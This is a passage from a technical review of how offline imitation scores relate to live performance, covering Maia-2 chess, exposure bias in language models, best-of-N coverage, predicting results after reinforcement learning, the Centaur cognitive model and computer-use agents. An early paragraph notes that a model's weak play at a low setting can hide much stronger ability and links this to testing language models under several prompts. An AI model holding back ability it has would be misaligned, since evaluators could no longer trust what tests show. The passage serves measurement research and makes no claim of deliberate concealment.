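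To check whether the new layer had simply learned to correct the activity it saw at low ratings, the researchers trained another version using only activity from the highest setting. This version still found the best move 80.0% of the time at ratings below 1200. Maia-2's activity at low ratings therefore already contained most of the information needed for the stronger move, in a form that a layer trained on expert settings could use.

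An imitation model's poor play at a low rating setting doesn't show the limit of what it can do. Maia-2's training rewards it for blundering where weak players blunder, so it can agree closely with those players and still be able to make much better moves. Jiao and colleagues therefore suggest testing models under several conditions, and note that prompts can have a similar effect on language models. They do not claim that language models work the same way, or that Maia-2 is deliberately concealing anything.

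The 82.8% applies only to positions the researchers chose, where Maia-2 already finds the best move at a high setting and, by definition, never finds it at the lowest. It therefore does not cover positions where Maia-2 misses the best move at every setting, and neither 14.4% nor 82.8% is Maia-2's accuracy in ordinary play.

The experiment also relied on knowing in advance which feature of each position mattered, which a player isn't told. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each of 71 features, using positions where the best move deals with that feature, and tested it on positions of the same kind. On positions where a different feature mattered, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original one at all but the lowest ratings. All the features can be read off the current board, so the experiment did not test whether the model also retains the ability to plan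 several moves ahead at low rating settings. The researchers also did not have the retrained versions play whole games, so it is unknown how many rating points the recovered moves would add.

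## Language models: next-step prediction and generated sequences

A language model imitates writers one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual training loss for language models is the same as that of behaviour cloning with log loss. The environment is very simple, because choosing a token just adds it to the text.

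During training, the model predicts each token of a human passage from the real tokens before it, a procedure called *teacher forcing*. Suppose the passage reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland", and the model predicts "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". Its next prediction still follows "Canberra", so the error doesn't carry forward. When the model generates text on its own, "Sydney" stays in the text. The most sensible continuation may then be "which lies on the coast", so one error leads to a second false statement about the capital, even though the second prediction was reasonable given the first.

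Researchers usually report *perplexity*, which is $e^{\ell}$ for an average log loss of $\ell$ per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

### Small models predict text better than people do

Language models can predict the next token of text more accurately than people can, even though people write the text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in random passages from the web, showing them the right answer after each guess. The participants made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% accuracy. GPT-3, a leading model of the time, scored 56% on the same dataset. Even a model with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more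 than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap may arise because people are unfamiliar with the way models divide text into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. They also estimated human perplexity by asking people which of two tokens was more likely, and by how much. People again did worse than small models, but some found the scoring confusing, and the method penalises anyone who is bad at expressing confidence as a percentage.

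The same people could write more coherent text than these small models. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to estimate how likely each possible continuation is. For example, a novelist can give a character any plausible surname. A model has to know how common each surname is to predict the choice well, but that knowledge does little to improve a novel.

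Human accuracy at next-token prediction therefore isn't a useful threshold for human-level competence, because a model can exceed it and still write badly. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that such a model may also be poor at planning, and that it may predict better than people partly because it can store more general knowledge.

### Does error build up in generated text?

The mismatch between training on human text and continuing from the model's own is called *exposure bias*. For years, many researchers suspected that it made generated text deteriorate as it got longer. Arora and colleagues tested this by applying the classical imitation bounds to GPT-2, a model from 2019. If $\epsilon$ is the average error per token on human text, they expect the total error over $H$ generated tokens to satisfy

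$$H\epsilon \le \text{total error} \le H^2\epsilon.$$

The lower end means the model does no worse on its own text than on human text. The error is the average amount by which the model's log probabilities fall short of the writer's. Nobody knows a human writer's probabilities, so Arora and colleagues replaced the writer with a second copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles.

They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages and let it continue each one to a length of up to 512 tokens. The total error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length. The table shows how far the total error exceeded $H\epsilon$ for several ways of choosing the next token. Beam search keeps several likely partial texts and extends them in parallel.

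| Choice of next token | Excess error | Repetition of four-token phrases | Different tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely | 61% | 90% | 7,833 |
| Beam search | 70% | 81% | 10,966 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% | 23,729 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% | 25,225 |
| Human text | – | 3% | 28,739 |

When GPT-2 always chose the most likely token, it tended to repeat itself, in one case writing the same sentence about a naval blockade over and over. All four decoding settings use the same model and so have the same perplexity. This is the study's clearest evidence that generated text can differ greatly even when perplexity is the same.

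Arora and colleagues also report that log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with error per token on human text, but only 0.40 with error per token on generated text. The first correlation is nearly true by definition. The second was computed across different lengths of text from a single model, so it doesn't show whether perplexity can be used to pick the better of two models. Another weakness is that the stand-in for a human writer was a model fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which doesn't teach it how a person would continue a passage that has already gone wrong.

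An earlier study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, reasoned that if a model's own text leads it into errors, it should write much better after a human-written beginning. They trained a model on Wikipedia and compared its continuations of human text with its continuations of its own text, sampling at temperature 1. With beginnings of 20 to 60 words, the two sets of continuations scored within 1% of each other on automatic measures, including variety and overlap with real text, and the difference didn't meaningfully grow as the beginnings got longer. For comparison, continuations of 60-word human beginnings scored about 10% better on one of the overlap measures than continuations of the same beginnings with their words shuffled.

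The model soon produced fairly good sentences even after a shuffled beginning, which He et al. call *self-recovery*. Ordinary prose seems to be a fairly recoverable task in the sense used for DAgger, since an odd sentence doesn't stop the next one from being sensible. A proof or a calculation is less recoverable, because one error can invalidate everything after it.

One study measured overlap with real text, and the other measured a gap in log probabilities. Overlap is a crude test of quality that can miss false statements or a loss of coherence, while a log-probability gap can be large without making the text noticeably worse. Arora and colleagues also had their model generate much longer text. Both studies used small models, so their results are weak evidence about current models, which often generate many thousands of tokens at a time.

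Training a model on its own outputs, the obvious remedy for exposure bias, doesn't always help. In the distillation experiments described earlier, Zhang, Gai and colleagues found no gain from it when a model was learning from an improved version of itself.

### When several attempts are allowed

If a computer can check the answer, as with many mathematics and programming problems, a model doesn't have to be right the first time. In *best-of-N sampling*, it produces $N$ answers and a checker picks the best. The model then needs to give good answers enough probability for at least one to appear among the $N$.

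Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with *coverage*. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the source of the training data gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the model's probability for the same response. The model misses a response at level $N$ if its probability is $N$ or more times too low. The coverage profile is the share of the source's responses that it misses:

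$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim P}\left[\frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

Lower is better, despite the name. If the source produces a certain proof 20% of the time and the model produces it 1% of the time, the ratio is 20, so the proof counts as missed at level 10 but not at level 50.

Chen and colleagues prove that low values of $\text{Cov}_N$ are enough for best-of-N to work. For instance, if $\text{Cov}_{20}$ is at most a half, a model's success rate with 120 attempts falls short of the source's by at most $\text{Cov}_{20}$ plus 5 percentage points. Low values are also necessary in the worst case, because for any model there is some task on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of $\text{Cov}_{2N}$.

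Log loss can be large even when coverage is good. Suppose a model matches the source exactly on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% gives every token half the probability that the source does. For responses of 1,000 tokens, its total log loss is $0.01 \times 1000 \times \ln 2 \approx 6.9$ above the minimum, and for 2,000 tokens it is 13.9 above. At either length, the model misses only 1% of responses. Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee from log loss alone, but with an excess of 6.9, $N$ would have to be more than $10^{30}$ to guarantee that the model misses at most 10% of responses.

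A model's expected log loss can even be infinite when it misses only 0.1% of responses. If one response in 1,000 is of a rare type, a training set of 500 examples will contain none of that type about 61% of the time. A model that copies the observed frequencies will then give that type a probability of zero.

Training on log loss still tends to produce good coverage. Chen and colleagues call this the coverage principle. When a model misses a training response at level $N$, its loss on that response is at least $\log N$ higher than the source's. A model that misses many responses is therefore unlikely to have the lowest total loss. The proof assumes that some available model matches the source, though some of their other results relax this assumption.

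### An experiment where lower loss meant worse coverage

Chen and colleagues trained small language models to find routes through graphs to test whether log loss and coverage could diverge in practice. In 90% of the fine-tuning examples, the demonstrator used one rule to choose between valid routes, and in the other 10% it used the opposite rule. Which rule applied could be calculated from the prompt, but the calculation was too difficult for the model to learn.

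A simplified version shows what happens to a model that can't tell the two cases apart. It can only decide how much probability to give each rule's route:

| Probability given to the common and rare rules | Average log loss | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |

The first model has the lower loss and is the better choice for a single attempt. With eight attempts it is worse, because it fails all eight 43% of the time in the rare cases.

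The real models showed a similar pattern. Their distance from the demonstrator, measured by log loss above its minimum, fell throughout fine-tuning, but coverage improved at first and then got worse as the models fitted the common rule more closely at the expense of the rare one. For small $N$, log loss and coverage predicted best-of-N success about equally well, but for large $N$, coverage was the better predictor.

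In a second experiment, the routes had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate steps, and a small share of the graphs were too hard to learn. The final excess loss grew in proportion to route length, while coverage stayed about the same.

A developer usually can't compute coverage, since the source's probabilities are unknown. Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament between saved versions of a model. For each version and each rival, the developer counts the held-out responses to which the rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability. The winner is the version whose largest count is smallest. In the first graph experiment, this picked better versions for best-of-N than choosing the lowest loss did. The tournament needs only recorded responses and the models' probabilities, so recordings can contain useful information that is lost by averaging over steps.

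### Predicting results after reinforcement learning

Developers often train reasoning models in two stages. The first, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), is behaviour cloning on worked solutions, typically written by a stronger model. The second, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for correct solutions it produces itself. This second stage is expensive, so developers want to predict which fine-tuned model will be best after it.

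Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and scored them on seven mathematics benchmarks. They compared three ways of predicting the final results from the fine-tuned model. One was its success rate on a single attempt, which is what developers normally look at. The others were its log loss on held-out solutions and the chance that at least one of 64 attempts would be right (*Pass@64*). These are the rank correlations between predicted and actual results:

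| Predictor | Llama 3 8B, same dataset | Mistral NeMo 12B, same dataset | Llama 3 8B, different datasets | Mistral NeMo 12B, different datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out log loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Among models fine-tuned on the same dataset, per-step loss on held-out examples predicted success after reinforcement learning better than success before it did. This seems to be due to overfitting. When Kang and colleagues repeated the same examples many times, success on one attempt kept improving, but held-out loss eventually rose sharply, and the models with high loss gained less from reinforcement learning. Mistral's success before reinforcement learning improved for up to four passes through the data, but its success afterward stopped improving beyond two passes.

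As with Cowling's robot policies, the rising loss was misleading about the model's current performance, but here it was a useful warning about how much the model could still learn.

Held-out loss can't be used to compare models fine-tuned on different datasets, because each dataset has its own held-out solutions and some are easier to predict than others. Kang and colleagues found that training on the shortest solutions raised success quickly but led to worse results after reinforcement learning than training on a random selection. Pass@64 could still rank these models, since it depends only on whether the answers are right.

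Pass@64 probably works because reinforcement learning of this kind can only reinforce a correct solution that the model sometimes finds. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves each problem 10% of the time. With one attempt per problem, A solves 50% and B solves 10%. With 64 attempts, A still solves only 50%, but B solves 99.9%. Training B would therefore produce correct solutions to reinforce on nearly every problem, compared with only half for A.

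The results cover only mathematics and one reinforcement learning algorithm. Kang and colleagues also left a third model, Qwen3 4B, out of the correlations. Fine-tuning greatly improved that model's success before reinforcement learning, but its final results were about the same regardless of the amount of data and got worse when the researchers repeated the examples.

### Centaur and the repetition rule

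Some language models are meant to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments, including their mistakes. The best known is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on written transcripts of 160 experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), the data cover over 10 million trials from about 60,000 people. Binz, Akata and colleagues reported that Centaur predicted participants' next choices better than specialised psychological models, and proposed using it to try out experiments before running them on people.

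Predicting someone's next choice from their previous ones can be much easier than behaving like them, just as copying a driver's last action is easier than driving. Suppose a person chooses between two options 100 times. Option 1 pays out 80% of the time and option 2 pays out 20%, but after trial 50 the odds swap without warning. The person picks option 1 through trial 53, notices the change and picks option 2 from then on.

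One rule ignores the rewards and repeats the last choice with a probability of 99%. After the first trial, its top prediction is right on 98 of 99 choices and wrong only at the switch. Its average log loss is 0.06, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

If the rule makes the choices itself, the change in odds does not make it switch to option 2. It has about a 10% chance of switching at least once in the ten trials after the change, the same as in any other ten trials. On average it collects 50 rewards in 100 trials, no better than tossing a coin, while the person collects about 78.

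In *free-running* simulation, a model makes its own choices and sees their results. The literature on Centaur calls this "open-loop", although it is closed-loop evaluation as this report has used the term so far. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) compared Centaur's predictions with its free-running behaviour on three tasks.

The first was a reversal task like the one above. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was built from, but in free-running simulation it adapted to the swap less than Llama did. In some runs it kept choosing option 1 to the end, and in others it seemed to switch between the options at random. The choices it had to predict came from a simple learning model, not from people, and that model was also the standard for the free-running comparison, so this task doesn't directly test how human Centaur's behaviour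 is.

The second task, which was in Centaur's training data, did use human choices. Participants made four instructed choices between two options, then either one or six free choices. When people have six free choices left rather than one, they try the option that looks worse more often, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur predicted participants' choices about as well as a specialised model. When free-running, it didn't try the worse-looking option more often with six choices left than with one. Unlike people, it also didn't pick the better option more often as the six choices went on.

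The third was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in the training data. Participants must work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. A specialised model with four adjustable parameters beat Centaur at prediction, so on this task the per-step score gave some warning of Centaur's problems in free-running simulation. In simulation, Centaur made many more mistakes than people, both sticking with a rule after negative feedback and abandoning one after positive feedback.

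Binz and colleagues had reported more favourable free-running results. In the second of these tasks, Centaur earned about as much as people and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In another task, its simulated participants varied in their learning strategies much as real ones do. These results are evidence that Centaur can do more than repeat itself. But a model can match people's average earnings without matching how their choices change from trial to trial, so the results don't rule out the problem that Namazova and colleagues found.

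Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, argue that Centaur continues a story about someone taking part in an experiment, rather than taking part itself. That might explain the runs that never adapted. When Centaur predicts a real person's choices, the earlier choices show what that person is like. In free-running simulation, it may treat its own first few choices as the same kind of evidence. If they happen to be identical, the most likely continuation is a participant who keeps repeating them. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

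Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of a standard learning task without training them on it, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur reportedly did. The researchers also point out that Centaur's good fit is unsurprising, since it was trained to match people's recorded choices.

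## Computer-use agents: matching recorded steps and completing tasks

A *computer-use agent* is a language model that operates software. It receives an instruction, a screenshot and a record of its earlier steps, and outputs an action such as clicking at certain coordinates, swiping or typing text. Developers train many of these agents on recordings of people using phones, browsers and desktop computers. They then test the agents by comparing their actions with those in further recordings, or by counting the tasks they complete in live software.

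### Scoring clicks and typed text

A step score depends on which parts of an action have to match. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores. *Type match* only requires the right kind of action, such as a click. *Exact match* also requires a click to land inside the box around the item the person clicked, a swipe to go in the same direction, and typed text to agree with the recording.

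Type match and exact match can differ widely. On one set of recordings from Chinese phone apps, the agent AgentCPM-GUI-8B scored 82.8% on type match and 54.3% on exact match. On another set of Chinese recordings, it scored 96.9% and 91.3%, so a step score is hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it came from.

The recordings also contain mistakes. *GUI-Libra* found that roughly 20% of the steps in AndroidControl, a widely used set of phone recordings, had errors in the action type or coordinates. The paper used a corrected sample for its own tests. On the original recordings, an agent that always acted correctly would lose credit for many of the faulty steps.

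### Measuring live success

In most live tests, the agent works on a running device and a program checks the result. OSWorld has 369 desktop tasks, each with its own starting setup and checking script. AndroidWorld has 116 phone tasks. Online-Mind2Web uses real websites and language-model judges, and its scores depend on the judge. One passed 19.3% of the attempts by the agent GUI-Libra-8B, and another passed 36.7%.

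Live scores also depend heavily on the setup. *GUI-Libra* reports a 7.8% success rate on AndroidWorld for the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists 22.0% for the same model, and 14.9% with the paper's own prompt. Small differences between runs matter too. In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave one agent 16 attempts at each OSWorld task, always taking its most likely output. The starting conditions differed only in details such as the system date. The agent completed 20.1% of the tasks on a single attempt, but 38.6% at least once in 16 attempts.

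In the same 2025 study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best live result on a revised version of OSWorld, at 61.4%. The best model with downloadable weights, OpenCUA-72B, reached 45.0%. Qu and colleagues' 2026 comparison includes GUI-Owl-32B, which completed 67.0% of AndroidWorld tasks.

### Valid alternatives and missing steps

One OSWorld task is to reopen the last closed browser tab. Wang and colleagues' agent did this in one step in some runs, by pressing Ctrl+Shift+T, and in many steps through the history menu in others. If the person in a recording used the menu, a scorer that compares the agent's steps with the recorded ones would count the shortcut as an error, even though it completes the task.

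The opposite problem arises when an agent changes a setting but doesn't click "Save". Its step score may barely drop, but the task has failed. Wang and colleagues saw otherwise correct attempts fail because of omissions like this.

Their own offline test, AgentNetBench, accepts several actions at each step, which reduces the first problem. But the list of accepted actions may not include every good one, and the recording can't show what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action.

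Results from real agents are consistent with both problems. *GUI-Libra* compared GPT-4o, which used a second model to locate items on the screen, with GUI-Libra-3B. GPT-4o matched fewer steps in web recordings (36.2% against 42.7%), but completed more tasks on live websites (24.3% against 21.3%) and far more on AndroidWorld (42.6% against 25.2%). GUI-Libra-3B had trained on recordings from some of the same sources as the test, so it had probably learned more of the demonstrators' habits.

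Lu and colleagues found the reverse when they used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-VL-7B for matching recorded actions. The model's step accuracy on AndroidControl rose from 52.7% to 59.0%, but its live success on AndroidWorld hardly changed (14.9% to 15.7%). On a set of web tasks, live success fell from 28.8% to 19.8%. Ordinary behaviour cloning raised AndroidWorld success to 21.7% while lowering step accuracy on another dataset, GUI Odyssey, from 52.4% to 43.2%.

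Step accuracy can also understate the benefit of written reasoning. *GUI-Libra* reports that training and testing its 3B model without written reasoning raised step accuracy slightly on web recordings, from 42.7% to 43.4%, but lowered it on phone recordings, from 55.8% to 48.7%. Live success on AndroidWorld fell by more than half, from 25.2% to 12.2%.

Qu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Reasoning made an agent's choices more varied, which helped on steps where the agent was usually wrong and hurt on steps where it was usually right. Overall, the agent did worse with reasoning when it had one attempt per step, but better when it had eight. An agent working live can often try something else when an action has no effect, but a standard step score counts only the first try.

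### When matching guarantees live success

*GUI-Libra* includes a theorem that gives a minimum live success rate, based on four quantities:

- $M$ is the average probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, which is the offline matching score.
- $\bar\eta$ is the average probability that it gives to valid actions other than the recorded one.
- $C$ measures distribution shift. It is the largest factor by which any situation is more common at some step of the policy's own attempts than in the recordings.
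- $H$ is the maximum number of steps.

The live success rate $J$ then satisfies

$$J \ge 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \bar\eta).$$

The quantity in brackets is the chance of an invalid action in a recorded situation. In the policy's own attempts, that chance is at most $C$ times as high at each step. Adding up this per-step limit over $H$ steps gives an upper limit on the chance of making any invalid action, and the theorem assumes that an attempt can't fail without one.

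In the earlier example from the same paper, the first policy had a 10% chance of choosing an invalid action and the second had a 50% chance. Suppose a task has three steps, each like the one in that example, and $C = 1$. The first policy succeeds at least 70% of the time, since $1 - 3 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. The second policy's matching score is twice as high, but the formula gives −0.5 for it, which guarantees no minimum success rate. If $C$ were 2, the first policy's guarantee would fall to 40%.

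The matching score $M$ is therefore a good guide to the guarantee only if $C$ and $\bar\eta$ stay about the same across policies. If a policy switches from the recorded action to an equally good one, $M$ falls and $\bar\eta$ rises by the same amount, so the guarantee doesn't change.

A developer can rarely calculate the guarantee, because ordinary recordings don't list the other valid actions and measuring $C$ requires live attempts. The theorem also requires every situation the agent reaches to occur in the recordings. Taken literally, this condition is violated if the screen shows a notification or date that isn't in the recordings.

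### Keeping the agent close to its starting point

The *GUI-Libra* researchers argue that limiting how far reinforcement learning changes an agent should make its step score more informative. They add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from their starting values. If the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation, then under some further conditions

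$$C \le C_{\text{start}} + \frac{H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the recordings taken up by the rarest situation.

This limit is too loose to be useful in practice. With 10,000 equally common situations, ten steps and an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.0001, it allows $C$ to rise by about 1,400.

The experiments are better evidence. They measured step accuracy on AndroidControl and live success on AndroidWorld for versions of the 3B and 7B models saved during training. The correlation between the two was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. The reported significance levels imply about 14 versions in each group. Without the penalty, the training reward kept rising while step accuracy on new recordings and live success got worse.

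All these versions came from two similar models with the same training data. As with Waymo's driving models, a close relationship within one design doesn't mean the score can rank different designs.

### Semi-online evaluation

In a standard step test, the agent's record of earlier steps comes from the person. In live use, it contains the agent's own actions and often its own reasoning. *Semi-online evaluation* puts the agent's own output into that record without running any live software. Lu and colleagues' version works like this:

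1. Show the agent the first recorded screenshot and let it choose an action.
2. If the action matches the recorded one, add the agent's own reasoning and action to its history, then show it the next recorded screenshot.
3. Continue until the first mismatch or the end of the task.
4. Record what share of the steps the agent completed and whether it finished the task.

The final score is the average of two figures, the mean share of steps completed and the share of tasks finished.

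When an agent's action doesn't match the recorded one, Qu and colleagues' version puts the recorded action into the history in place of the agent's and continues. It then reports the share of all steps that matched. Suppose an agent matches every step of a five-step task except the third. It scores 80% in this test, but in Lu and colleagues' test, which stops at the first mismatch, it completes 40% of the steps and doesn't finish the task.

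Both versions still count valid alternatives as mismatches. In the browser example, pressing Ctrl+Shift+T would be a mismatch if the person had used the menu. This may be one reason why UI-S1-7B, Lu and colleagues' best 7B model, finished only 16.3% of its semi-online tasks but 34.0% of the live tasks in AndroidWorld. However, the two tests use different tasks.

### Correlations with live results

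Several studies compare these scores with live success. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in live success that a straight-line relationship with the score accounts for:

| Study | Models compared | Live test | Standard step score | Semi-online score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5 | OSWorld, 15-step limit | 0.92 | – |
| Lu and colleagues | 11 or fewer | AndroidWorld | 0.47 | 0.93 |
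| Qu and colleagues | 6 | AndroidWorld | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Wang and colleagues say that models generally rank in the same order on AgentNetBench as in live tests. The 0.92 figure comes from the five models with both scores in their tables, and it mostly reflects the difference between two groups. Two general-purpose Qwen models matched 64.8% and 67.0% of steps and completed 3.0% and 4.4% of live tasks, while three specialised agents matched 73.1% to 79.1% of steps and completed 24.3% to 29.7% of tasks.

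Among those three, OpenAI's agent had the lowest step score but completed more tasks in live testing than OpenCUA-7B (26.0% against 24.3%). With a limit of 100 steps, its lead widened (31.4% against 26.6%). Wang and colleagues note that the OpenCUA models had an advantage on the offline test because their training data came from the same collection as the test.

Lu and colleagues' figure of 0.934 for the semi-online score is the highest of all, but it probably comes from a selection of models. Across the eleven entries in their main results table that have both a semi-online score and an AndroidWorld result, $R^2$ is only about 0.57. For the nine models that also have a step score on AndroidControl, $R^2$ is about 0.71 for the semi-online score and 0.50 for the step score. The semi-online score still correlates more strongly with AndroidWorld results, but the gap is much smaller than in the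 published figures.

Qu and colleagues published the data for all six of their models:

| Model | Standard step score | Semi-online score | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 67.0% |

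Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking had the lowest standard step score but completed four times as many live tasks as Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Its semi-online score was higher than Qwen2.5-VL-3B's, which matches the live results.

The advantage of the semi-online score depends on one weak model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Without it, $R^2$ is 0.67 for the standard score and 0.65 for the semi-online score. Another table in the paper lists Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking's semi-online score as 54.8%, not 57.7%. Using the lower figure would reduce the semi-online score's $R^2$ across all six models from 0.62 to about 0.54.

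Six models are too few to settle the question. An $R^2$ of 0.62 corresponds to a correlation of 0.79, but the usual 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.06 to 0.98. For the standard score's correlation, the interval runs from −0.27 to 0.96. Some of the models are also closely related, so they provide less evidence than six independent ones would. The live results are uncertain too, because Qu and colleagues use 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, while *GUI-Libra* reports 30.4% for the same model on the same benchmark.

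### From step accuracy to task length

High step accuracy can still mean frequent failure on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. It completes $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, so

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

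Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to show how small gains in accuracy can greatly extend the tasks a model can complete. The table gives approximate task lengths in steps:

| Accuracy per step | 50% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

At these accuracies, halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% increases that length from 69 steps to 138, although it looks like a minor improvement on a step test.

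In the formula, $p$ is the chance that an action is right, not the chance that it matches a recording. OpenCUA-32B matched 79.1% of steps on AgentNetBench and completed 34.8% of OSWorld tasks with a limit of 100 steps. Wang and colleagues say that most of those OSWorld tasks need more than 15 steps. If 79.1% were the agent's accuracy and every error made the task fail, it would complete only 3% of 15-step tasks. The two tests use different tasks, but the gap between 3% and 34.8% is large enough to suggest that many mismatches were valid actions or mistakes the agent could recover from.

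### When some steps are harder than others

The formula also assumes that every step is equally difficult. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this assumption with a puzzle in which a model has to swap two rows of coloured pieces. They gave the models the solution strategy, which left only the execution to them. On most moves the models almost never made a mistake, but on a few moves o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. The difficult moves varied from model to model.

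At the same average accuracy, an agent is less likely to complete a task if its errors are concentrated in a few steps. Agent A in the earlier example is the extreme case, since its only error always falls on the decisive step.

Differences between tasks can have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and is 98% accurate per step on the rest, for an average of 99%. The formula gives a completion rate of 13% for 200-step tasks, but the agent completes about 51%, nearly all of them from the easy half.

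As with the chess models, a majority vote can't remove a mistake that keeps recurring. Pushkin and Abbé instead had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, so that the consequences of a bad move might become apparent. They then combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles of 195 moves, whereas handling each move separately failed on puzzles longer than 143 moves.

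### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy stays constant as a task gets longer. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

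Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, apparently because the text had become long, while models with over 200 billion parameters remained almost perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered the large models' accuracy too.

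Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a history full of errors with more errors. This resembles the exposure bias that researchers have long suspected in generated text. Pushkin and Abbé found a helpful version of the same effect. GPT-5.2 was much more accurate on later moves if its first predicted move was right.

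Self-conditioning can't reduce the chance of completing a task without any errors, because it starts only after the first error. It matters for tasks that allow some errors, since a harmless error can make a serious one more likely.

Standard step tests can't measure this effect because the history they give the agent consists of the person's actions. The two versions of semi-online evaluation can't either, because one stops at the first mismatch and the other replaces the mismatched action with the recorded one. In both, the agent never has to continue from a history that contains its own mistakes.

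Models that reason before answering seem to avoid the problem, at least on the addition task. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. They didn't refer to those answers and seemed to work out each total afresh. For models without reasoning, removing the earlier turns from the history reduced the effect, but asking them to check their own work did not fully solve it.

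Reasoning also let models do much more in a single reply. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add even four numbers, while the related reasoning model R1 managed over 100. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, which under the formula corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per addition.

### Recovering from mistakes

The formula is too pessimistic when an agent can correct its errors. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 10% of steps but notices and undoes nine out of ten mistakes. Only 1% of its steps then leave an uncorrected mistake, so it has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, not counting the steps spent on corrections. Without corrections, it would have the same chance of completing only about 7.

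Wang and colleagues tried to teach this skill by keeping demonstrations that contained mistakes. Another language model identified the wrong steps and explained what had happened. The researchers excluded the wrong actions from training, but the later steps included reasoning about the error and how to correct it. Learning this would not raise the agent's step score unless the test recordings also contained mistakes and corrections.

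Raising the limit on OSWorld from 50 steps to 100 increased OpenCUA-32B's success rate only from 34.1% to 34.8%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 43.9% to 41.5%. This is partly because most tasks need fewer than 50 steps, but Wang and colleagues also found that agents often failed to recognise their own mistakes and used the extra steps to repeat the same actions.

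## Safety: rare and irreversible actions

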